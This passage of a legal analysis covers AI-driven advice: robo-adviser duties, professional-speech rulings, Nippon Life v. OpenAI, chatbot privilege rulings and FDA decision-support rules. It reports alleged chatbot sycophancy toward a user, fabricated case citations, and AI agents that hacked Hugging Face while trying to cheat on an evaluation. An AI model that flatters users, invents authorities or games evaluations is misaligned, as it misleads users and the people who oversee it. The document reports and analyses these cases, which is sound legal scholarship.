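Robo-advisers, online services that manage investments with software, became popular in the 2010s. A new client answers questions about her age, income, savings and goals, when she will need the money, and what she would do if her investments lost a fifth of their value. The software converts the answers into a risk score and uses it to select one of the firm's model portfolios, usually a mix of low-cost index funds.

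Suppose a client deposits $10,000 and the program uses her score to put 80 percent in stock funds and 20 percent in bond funds. If the stocks rise 50 percent and the bonds stay flat, she has $12,000 in stocks out of $14,000, or about 86 percent. The program then sells $800 of stock funds and buys bond funds to restore the original proportions, without her approving the trades.

The tailoring can be shallow. A firm might offer only ten portfolios and give the same one to every client with the same score. LegalZoom's lawyers had stressed identical output in their defense, but it does not stop the SEC from treating robo-advisers as investment advisers. The firm, not the client, decides which portfolio suits her. A firm that manages many accounts identically also risks running an unregistered mutual fund. The SEC's safe harbor for such programs encourages tailoring, because it requires the firm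 to manage each account according to the client's own situation and to let her impose reasonable restrictions.

In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers on disclosure, questionnaires and internal compliance. The staff advised firms to tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what the algorithm assumes, and when a human might override it. They also advised firms to collect enough information through the questionnaire to support suitable advice, and suggested explaining difficult questions on screen and flagging contradictory answers. Once a firm accepts the role of adviser, it is legally expected to provide the kind of help that a Florida court forbade Marilyn Brumbaugh, the divorce typist, to give.

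### A duty that belongs to the firm

The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Act sets out what advisers owe their clients, and it expressly covers automated advisers. Under the duty of care, an adviser must reasonably understand a client's objectives and advise in her best interest. It must also seek the best execution of trades when it chooses the broker, and monitor her investments to the extent the relationship calls for it. Under the duty of loyalty, it may not put its own interests ahead of hers, and it must disclose conflicts fully enough for her to give informed consent. A contract can narrow the service but cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether.

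These duties bind the firm, not its program. In 2022 three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, over a robo-adviser advertised as charging no advisory fee. The SEC found that the portfolios held large amounts of cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit, and that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions. The software allocated the cash as Schwab had designed it to, so the breach was entirely the company's.

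A robo-adviser that trades without asking the client has discretionary authority. One without that authority can only recommend trades, which the client approves or rejects. Both owe the client a fiduciary duty, so advice alone is enough to create one. An adviser with discretion is closer to an ordinary legal agent, because its trades bind the client, who has no chance to stop a bad one.

A broker may give advice that is incidental to selling securities without registering as an adviser. The broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation, but generally need not monitor the account afterward. The SEC explained in 2019 that unlimited discretion over an account goes beyond incidental advice, so a broker with that discretion must register as an adviser.

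### Chatbots with access to a portfolio

In May, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was letting some American subscribers connect ChatGPT to their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. The chatbot can analyze a user's balances, debts and investments and give personalized guidance, but it cannot move money. The Next Web observed that human advisers are legally required to act in a client's best interest, while ChatGPT has no such obligation and its platform carries advertising. OpenAI warns users that the tool "is not a replacement for professional financial advice."

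An answer based on one user's holdings would fit badly within the publisher exclusion, because it is personalized and goes only to that user. But OpenAI could argue that it doesn't meet the definition of an adviser in the first place, because its customers pay for a general-purpose chatbot and a summary of someone's spending is not advice about securities. That argument is harder to make when the chatbot tells a user to sell one fund and buy another. The disclaimer may not help much either, because the Advisers Act, unlike the Texas statute on legal software, has no exemption for products that carry a warning.

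Regulators have not settled the point. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* reports that Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, gave a speech in February 2026 listing possible questions about an AI model, including whether it would "require registration as an investment adviser." Daly also said that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but that a model able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

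In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest when they used such technology with investors, rather than only disclose them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. InnReg, a compliance consultancy, writes that the agency has since relied on existing law, examinations and enforcement. The withdrawal left registered firms' fiduciary duties in place. The rule would not have settled whether a chatbot's maker is an adviser, because it would have covered only brokers and advisers.

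Some brokerages now let customers connect outside AI agents that trade for them. In June, seven members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC to ask when such an agent or its developer must register, and whether either owes the customer a fiduciary duty. Their letter describes disclaimers in which brokerages say they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. If the developer is not an adviser and the broker only carries out orders, the customer could have the equivalent of a discretionary manager, but nobody would owe her a discretionary manager's duties. A robo-adviser's client would have better protection, even if the program only rebalanced two funds.

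SEC Chairman Paul Atkins favors regulatory flexibility. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he cited the flexibility the SEC gave electronic trading systems in the 1990s, after several years of case-by-case permissions. *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that the SEC's investment management director told advisers in October not to wait for guidance on AI. Competitors of AI tools have noticed the lack of regulation. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) quotes the president of Osaic, a wealth management company, as saying there was "no way" she would give her bank details to an "unregulated AI tool."

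### Can a state license tailored speech?

If regulators required a license for chatbots that give personal advice, providers could object that advice is speech. Under White's test, that objection would fail, because he thought licensing personal advice raised no First Amendment problem. Several appeals courts adopted his view, and one applied it in 2013 to a Virginia fortune teller who gave clients individual readings.

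The Supreme Court undercut those decisions in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court sided with the centers and refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It still allowed states to require some factual disclosures and to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, as malpractice law does. In *Upsolve v. James*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that, under *NIFLA*, licensing laws get no special protection from First Amendment challenges.

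The nonprofit Upsolve tested that reading in New York. It wanted to train nonlawyers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to give free advice to people sued by debt collectors. The volunteers would explain how to fill in a simple court form, the service Brumbaugh could not provide. In 2022 a trial judge temporarily blocked New York from enforcing its licensing rules against them. He considered the rules content-based, meaning that they depend on what a speaker says. That made them subject to strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and he thought they would probably fail.

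The Second Circuit overturned the order in *Upsolve v. James* (2025). The judges accepted that the volunteers' advice was speech but held that the rules were content-neutral, because they apply to anyone who advises a particular person on that person's legal problem, whatever the advice. New York therefore had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. On this reasoning, tailoring helps the state defend its law, because the state can argue that it is regulating a relationship rather than a topic.

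When the case returned to the trial court, a judge ruled in early 2026 that the volunteers had no First Amendment right to give the advice (opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge to the 2025 decision. The case is now before the Second Circuit again. According to Shapiro's *Amicus Brief*, the main question there is whether New York must produce evidence that such advice harms anyone.

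The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened the argument for protecting professional speech in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held 8–1 that the ban regulated her talk therapy based on viewpoint and was subject to strict scrutiny. It rejected the idea that professional speech is "some separate category of speech subject to diminished constitutional protection," as quoted in the Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken*.

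*Chiles* does not decide Upsolve's case. Colorado told a licensed counselor which views she could express, while New York decides who may advise clients and leaves the content of the advice to the adviser. A state could still license advisers even if it lost the power to dictate what they say. But White's idea that the First Amendment does not apply to licensed advice is now very hard to defend, and states will have to give reasons for their licensing laws.

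### Protecting speakers and protecting clients

Upsolve's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025) argue that "legal advice is advice," and that a government cannot criminalize giving it. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, object that New York criminalizes a conversation because of its content. The volunteers could publish a guide to the same form, as Dacey could publish his, but could not tell a defendant which box applies to her. The restriction also harms listeners, especially those who cannot afford a lawyer. After *Chiles*, Bloomberg Law's *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* (2026) argued similarly that patients benefit when their doctors can speak their minds.

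The case for regulation starts from the client's inability to judge the advice she gets. She consults a professional because she does not know the answer, and she may have lost her savings by the time the advice proves wrong. Chemerinsky (2026), in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, warns that *Chiles*, if courts follow it, could endanger countless rules on what professionals say. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling reduces the authority of professions and governments to enforce standards of practice. Malpractice suits can partly substitute for regulation, but they come after the harm and do little good against an adviser without money.

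Both arguments have merit, but how much each one matters depends on what the adviser can do. Lowe's client lost control of $10,000 because Lowe was holding the money, not because of anything he wrote. A rule about who may hold or trade other people's money mainly regulates conduct, so a free-speech defense would help a chatbot that only gives advice much more than an AI agent that places orders. Requiring disclosure is also easier to justify than a ban. White, who would not let the SEC stop Lowe from publishing, saw no serious constitutional obstacle to making newsletter publishers disclose their conflicts of interest.

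AI companies would face another difficulty in claiming the pastor's rights. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A company might answer that it speaks through its program, as a publisher speaks through a book. That argument would help it against a licensing law but make it harder to deny that the advice was its own.

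## ChatGPT as legal adviser: Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, was practicing law without a license. The insurer had spent about a year answering court papers from Graciela Dela Torre, whom it had once insured, and it alleged that ChatGPT had drafted them.

According to Nippon, ChatGPT analyzed a letter from Dela Torre's lawyer, supported her position against him and generated her legal arguments. That involves much more tailoring and judgment than the form-filling software in other disputes, but Dela Torre sent the papers to the court herself.

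### The settlement and the lawyer's letter

Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), the insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, and stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled on January 2, 2024. She received a payment and gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court then dismissed her case "with prejudice," meaning she could not bring it again.

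A year later she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that errors and missing documents had affected the settlement and that she wanted to challenge it. Probst replied on January 7, 2025 that there had been no errors and the case could not be reopened. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, saying he had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction. She then fired her lawyers.

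She then allegedly told ChatGPT about the settlement and asked how to get out of it. ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules, which lets a judge reopen a finished case on limited grounds. One argument was that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The draft relied on a part of the rule that covers misconduct by an opposing party, so it did not apply to her own lawyers even if the story was true. A layperson would have had trouble spotting that mistake.

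Dela Torre filed the motion on January 22. The judge denied it three weeks later, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." By Nippon's count, she filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the closed case. Meanwhile she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon as a defendant. In that suit she filed 44 motions and similar papers, along with 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. After the judge gave Nippon's lawyer extra time because he had been hurt in an accident, Dela Torre asked for proof of his injuries.

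One of her papers cited a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* Nippon's lawyers found no case with that name and citation. When they asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot gave the same citation and summarized the supposed ruling.

Nippon infers partly from the papers' style that ChatGPT drafted them, citing a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. Dela Torre told the court that she regarded ChatGPT as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like" her. No court has yet made findings about what the chatbot told her.

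### Three claims and $10.3 million

Nippon sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement contract, aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the courts, and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre further legal help.

To win on the contract claim, Nippon Life must prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced her to break it. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew because she had described the settlement to ChatGPT. This argument would be strong if ChatGPT were an employee, since the law generally treats what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer. It is much weaker if ChatGPT is an instrument like e-mail, since an e-mail company does not know the contents of every message on its servers. Nippon Life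 adds that OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to monitor conversations, but it does not identify anyone who read hers.

Inducement is also hard to prove. Four days before Probst sent the letter that she showed to ChatGPT, Dela Torre had told him she wanted to reopen the case. Nippon itself alleges that the chatbot "encouraged and reinforced" her desire, which is not the same as giving her the idea. ChatGPT probably had more effect on the number of filings than on her decision to reopen the case. Nippon argues that someone with injured hands and no legal training could not have produced so many without it.

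That is relevant to the second claim, abuse of process, which means using court procedures for a purpose they were not designed to serve. Nippon says the purpose was revenge. It cites decisions from outside Illinois that hold people liable for knowingly helping with such abuse, so it again has to show what OpenAI knew.

Nippon also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that it could train its models on their data, and that ChatGPT helped Dela Torre break the settlement to keep her engaged. A lawyer who encouraged a hopeless case to keep a client would be disloyal to that client. Nippon has not shown that this design explains Dela Torre's conversations, although there is evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* cites a study led by Myra Cheng that found widespread flattery of this kind in commercial models,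 including OpenAI's.

The licensing claim does not depend on intent in the same way. The Illinois statute that Nippon invokes forbids practicing law without a license, and an unlicensed adviser who means well can still violate it.

### OpenAI's defense and Nippon's reply

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. In its motion, quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company denied that ChatGPT is a person or that it has or uses "any degree of legal knowledge or skill." It argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI also argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse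 the chatbot.

OpenAI argued against the other two claims by saying that ChatGPT cannot know or intend anything in the sense the law requires, because it predicts the most appropriate sequence of words from its training. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of taking incompatible positions, since it also praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice."

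Those two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests. A tool can be useful without intending anything, as a calculator is at tax time. The claim that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge or skill is harder to believe. A system that picks a procedural rule, fits a client's story to it and drafts the motion is doing work that takes skill when a lawyer does it, however the system produces the words. Nippon notes that ChatGPT passed the bar exam with a score of 297.

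In its reply, Nippon shifted its focus from the chatbot to OpenAI, arguing that if ChatGPT is a tool, the company is responsible for it under product liability law. As Kalish recounts, Nippon also argued that OpenAI had shown its own intent through the way it trained the model, and cited legal scholars who find behavioral signs of intent in AI agents. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. Nippon's own complaint had made desire relevant by defining inducement as conduct that conveys a desire to influence someone to break a contract.

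Nippon then filed OpenAI's description of how a group of its AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had written that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and went to "extreme lengths" to reach it. This is awkward for OpenAI, which describes its chatbot as a word predictor, because it shows that systems built on word prediction can pursue a goal through many steps. But those agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, so their conduct is poor evidence that the ChatGPT of January 2025 was trying to break an insurance settlement.

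The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026, and there is no known later ruling on OpenAI's motion.

### Why the choice of statute matters

Illinois has two laws against practicing law without a license. The Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, says that "no person" may practice without a license from the state's Supreme Court. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon sued only under the Attorney Act.

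OpenAI can argue that the Attorney Act does not cover ChatGPT because ChatGPT is not a person. Nippon answers that OpenAI practices law through ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* identifies the core legal question as whether this makes OpenAI subject to the Act. A corporation is a person for many legal purposes, but it cannot take a bar exam or join the bar, so a judge might read the Act as applying only to human beings.

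Under the 1917 law, it would hardly have mattered that the chatbot is not a person, since the law was written for corporations and the defendant is one. The dispute would then have been about whether OpenAI supplied Dela Torre with legal services or with a tool she used to do her own legal work.

Nippon has some support for using the older law. The complaint takes its definition of legal practice from a 1933 Illinois Supreme Court decision against an organization, an association of real estate taxpayers. That definition includes preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. The Ninth Circuit also treated the company behind the Ziinet bankruptcy website as the preparer of its customers' papers, though no employee had met those customers. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law.

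If the judge dismisses the licensing claim because the Attorney Act covers only humans, the decision will reveal little about whether chatbots can give tailored legal advice. Courts often let plaintiffs amend their complaints, and Nippon could ask to add the 1917 law.

### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published new usage policies that prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Nippon alleges that before then, OpenAI's terms had not prohibited people from using ChatGPT for legal advice or drafting. It argues that the delay shows OpenAI was complicit, because the company knew people were using the chatbot this way.

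The policy's earlier wording is less helpful to Nippon. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* quotes the previous version, from January 29, 2025. It already listed "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" among activities forbidden to users if they could significantly harm others' safety, wellbeing or rights. OpenAI published that version a week after Dela Torre filed her motion to reopen the case, and before most of her other filings.

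Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request after the October change, and that OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behavior. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, saw the wording as an attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, pointed out that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could even sue that user for breaking its terms.

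The policy probably does not help either side much in court. Federal evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove that the defendant was at fault, so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. OpenAI can hold users to terms they accepted, but Nippon did not accept any, and a warning to Dela Torre does not compensate Nippon for having to answer her motions.

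The October wording also left it unclear who was providing the advice, since a woman who asks about her own case is not advising anyone. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, resolved this by prohibiting "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice that requires a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule now applies to businesses that build products with OpenAI's models, and a person who asks ChatGPT about her own lawsuit no longer seems to break it.

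The new wording nearly describes what Nippon accuses OpenAI of doing. If a start-up offered the public a chatbot that read people's legal letters and drafted their motions with no lawyer involved, OpenAI could cut off the start-up's access. OpenAI might reply that ChatGPT is a general-purpose product and the start-up's chatbot is a legal one. But that distinction concerns how a company presents its product and would make no difference to the tenant or patient reading the answer.

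OpenAI's separate rule for outward action bars users from automating high-stakes steps in legal matters, including submissions, without human review. Dela Torre apparently complied, since she filed the papers herself. Her case shows that human review may achieve little when the reviewer cannot judge the work.

### A defective product instead of an unlicensed lawyer

Two commentaries published by Stanford Law School argue that Nippon's licensing claim focuses on the wrong question. One of them, *Designed to Cross*, proposes treating OpenAI as the manufacturer of a badly designed product. Under product liability law, a design is defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Here the alternative would have been a chatbot that explains the law but refuses to draw a legal conclusion about an individual user's situation. On this view, ChatGPT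 went beyond explaining the law when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong.

The approach has clear advantages. A court would not have to decide whether a program can practice law, and OpenAI could not rely on a disclaimer to excuse an unreasonably dangerous design. A ruling about the design would also apply to every user, whereas a ruling about one conversation might lead to lawsuits over all the others.

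But the approach is a poor fit for Nippon. Since 1982, Illinois courts have generally refused to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases, and Nippon's main loss is its legal bill. A user who was physically injured after following a chatbot's advice would have a better case.

The proposed alternative would also have a downside for users. A hard-coded refusal to draw conclusions about anyone's situation would have stopped ChatGPT from encouraging Dela Torre, but also from telling her that Probst was right and that the settlement was final. A design that gave her a correct tailored answer would have been better for her.

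### When a user's conversations can be used against her

The same classification also matters to users when courts decide whether people involved in a case must hand over material they made with a chatbot. Two federal courts ruled on this question on February 10, 2026, and Stanford Law School describes both rulings.

Two protections were at issue. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent, but the client usually loses it by sharing them with an outsider. The work-product rule protects material that a party or the party's lawyer prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. This protection is harder to lose, and in many courts it lasts unless an opponent gets the material.

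In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to generate documents. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Privilege depends on a relationship of trust with a licensed human professional who owes the client fiduciary duties and can face discipline for misconduct, and Claude is not one. Heppner's conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic reserved the right in its privacy policy to disclose user data to others, including government authorities. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had not directed him to use Claude.

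In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, a plaintiff without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan held that the work-product rule protected her material. Because she represented herself, she did not need a lawyer's direction for the rule to apply. Under the precedents that bind Michigan's federal courts, she could lose the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary. Patti regarded AI programs as tools, not persons, so typing her thoughts into one did not disclose them to an adversary.

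Both judges therefore declined to treat the chatbot as a person, with opposite results for the user. Heppner lost the privilege because a tool cannot be his lawyer, while Warner kept her protection because a tool cannot be an outsider to whom she revealed her strategy. Like Warner, someone who writes in a notebook has not consulted a lawyer, but she has not disclosed anything to anyone either.

The comparison with a notebook fails where *Heppner* relied on the privacy policy, because no company stores a copy of what someone writes in a notebook. Rakoff considered the company behind the program, much as Nippon wants the Chicago court to do. Even if a chatbot is a tool, using it may also disclose what the user types to the company that runs it.

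Stanford Law School's commentary suggests that Dela Torre's position was like Heppner's. That seems right for Probst's letter, a lawyer's confidential advice that she allegedly uploaded to a consumer service, but not for the motions she prepared after firing him, because by then she was representing herself, as Warner was. Neither decision binds a court in Illinois, but the difference could matter to Nippon, since Dela Torre's conversations with ChatGPT would be the best evidence of its responses to her.

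These rulings also show that users give up privilege when their adviser owes them no duties. Privilege protects confidences because lawyers owe their clients loyalty and can lose their licenses. A legislature could extend a similar protection to chatbot conversations, but on Rakoff's reasoning, someone would first have to owe the user those duties.

### What regulators could do

Many people without lawyers already use AI. Kalish cites two recent studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. Software that flags AI writing makes mistakes, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the filings. It includes clear answers to debt collectors written with a chatbot's help as well as filings that cite precedents a chatbot invented.

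The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Evidence of harm from chatbots' legal advice consists mostly of individual cases, and nobody counts the people who decided against a hopeless lawsuit because of a chatbot's advice.

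New York Senate bill S7263, introduced in 2025, takes the strictest approach. In its original form, it would forbid chatbot owners to let their chatbots give any substantive response or advice, in law or another licensed profession, that would be a crime for an unlicensed human to give. Users could sue for damages, and owners could not defend themselves by saying they had told users they were talking to a machine. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person would not help it under the bill, because the test is whether the advice would be a crime if a human gave it.

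The bill would protect people from advice like what Dela Torre allegedly received. It would also address allegations like those reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say the chatbot was effectively practicing medicine. But a company facing that liability would have good reason to make its chatbot refuse questions it could answer well. Roberts made the same objection to OpenAI's much milder policy, telling Bloomberg Government that it was "really just going to hurt pro se litigants," people who represent themselves.

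Others want to loosen the licensing rules. A 2025 paper from the National Center for State Courts, which supports state judiciaries, and the Thomson Reuters Institute called for modernizing them so that AI could improve access to justice. One way to do this is to certify legal AI systems. Under Stanford Law School's proposal, outside reviewers would vet a system before its release, much as Apple reviews apps, and certification would reduce the developer's liability. The system would have to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions, keep records of its reasoning and tell the user what information about her court and case it lacked. A user who got no tailored conclusions would have little more than Dacey's readers had. A certifier could instead test whether a system's tailored answers were accurate, for example on common eviction defenses in one state.

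A state's enforcers could also leave the law as it is and publish a policy of not prosecuting developers whose AI tools meet certain conditions. This would be quicker than passing a statute, and they could withdraw the policy if people were getting hurt. But it would give developers limited reassurance, because it would not stop private companies like Nippon from suing.

Regulators can use consumer-protection law against bad products without deciding whether those products practice law. The Federal Trade Commission did this with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming without evidence that its service matched a human lawyer, terms under which a good service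 could have kept operating.

These laws can carry much larger penalties. In March 2026, according to Stanford Law School, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The jury considered how Meta had designed and described its products, and did not have to treat the company as the author of users' posts. A similar case against a chatbot's provider could rest on claims about the chatbot passing the bar exam, or on a design that agrees with users to keep them engaged.

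Consumer protection law would help Nippon less, because Nippon did not buy legal help from ChatGPT or rely on its advertising. Its most direct protection is the court's power over the person who files. Federal rules require both lawyers and people without lawyers to sign their papers and make a reasonable inquiry into whether their arguments have any basis. A judge can penalize someone who does not, and can require a person who keeps filing baseless papers to get permission before filing more. Under these rules, Dela Torre is responsible for what she files as the user of a tool. But the court's powers cannot recover $300,000 from a woman who has told the court that she is poor, which may be one reason Nippon sued OpenAI.

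## Medical software and chatbots that advise patients

In the United States, a company needs no medical license, and often no government approval, to sell doctors software that recommends a treatment for one named patient. Courts relied heavily on tailoring to distinguish legal forms from legal advice and newsletters from investment advisers. The rules Congress wrote for medical software in 2016 depend instead on whether a health professional receives the recommendation and can check the reasons for it.

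### Four conditions for the exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a program can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Depending on the risk, the maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must meet all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

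Under one condition, the software may not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing, so a program that reads X-rays is a device even if it explains its results clearly. The software must also work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines, and give its support or recommendations to a health care professional. It must let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software to make a decision about an individual patient.

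None of these conditions limits tailoring. The exemption assumes that a doctor who can follow the reasoning makes the decision herself. If she decides badly, she can lose her license or be sued for malpractice.

But a doctor who can check a recommendation may not do so. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

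### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA calls this tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion "automation bias", and this bias was one reason the agency read the exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. Under that guidance, exempt software could offer a doctor a list of options but not one specific diagnosis or treatment. It also could not support urgent decisions, which leave no time for review. The FDA recommended that makers explain in plain language how the algorithm worked, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in tests.

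When a developer's program found the one right treatment, the rule on options gave the developer a reason to add a worse one. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also relaxed its position on software that calculates a patient's risk of a disease. Software for urgent decisions is still not exempt.

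Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Medmarc considers it a significant relaxation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation. The statute has not changed, and the FDA could reverse its enforcement policy without asking Congress. But the change could be large for language models, because they often answer a question with one recommendation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as promoting AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI. They also find it unusual that the agency made such changes without seeking public comment.

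### The same dose for a doctor and a patient

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who weighs 55 kilograms has an irregular heartbeat and needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day. Under the drug's label, patients get half that dose if they meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a blood test that suggests weak kidneys. A program reads her record, recommends 2.5 milligrams twice a day, and shows her doctor the rule and the two facts that triggered it.

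The doctor can check this in a minute. She may also know something the record omits, such as a recent fall or another drug the patient takes. On a strict reading of the 2022 guidance, a single dose could have counted as a specific treatment and made the program a device. Under the 2026 version, the program should fall outside the device rules because the label supports only one dose.

Now the company sells the program to patients, and the same woman sees the same dose and explanation. The exemption no longer applies, because it covers only recommendations to health care professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The program is probably a device, and the company may need the FDA's permission to sell it. A state might also ask whether the company is practicing medicine,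 since no licensed person has made the decision.

The tailoring and the judgment are unchanged, but the patient may not know which missing facts would make the dose wrong. Christiana Pillot had the same problem with the exemptions in her bankruptcy papers.

The statute uses a professional qualification to decide who can review a recommendation, which makes the rule easy to apply but crude. This patient knows her age and weight and could check the dose against the label's rule herself, whereas a hurried doctor might approve it without reading the reasons. A language model's explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor can still compare the explanation with the label, but a patient is more likely to accept it without checking.

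Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company that advertises a dosing program for patients has made that intent clear. OpenAI could again point out that ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, even when it answers the same dosing question.

### Bowen Wan's tapering schedule

On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. According to Law360, her parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for her to stop taking her anti-seizure drug.

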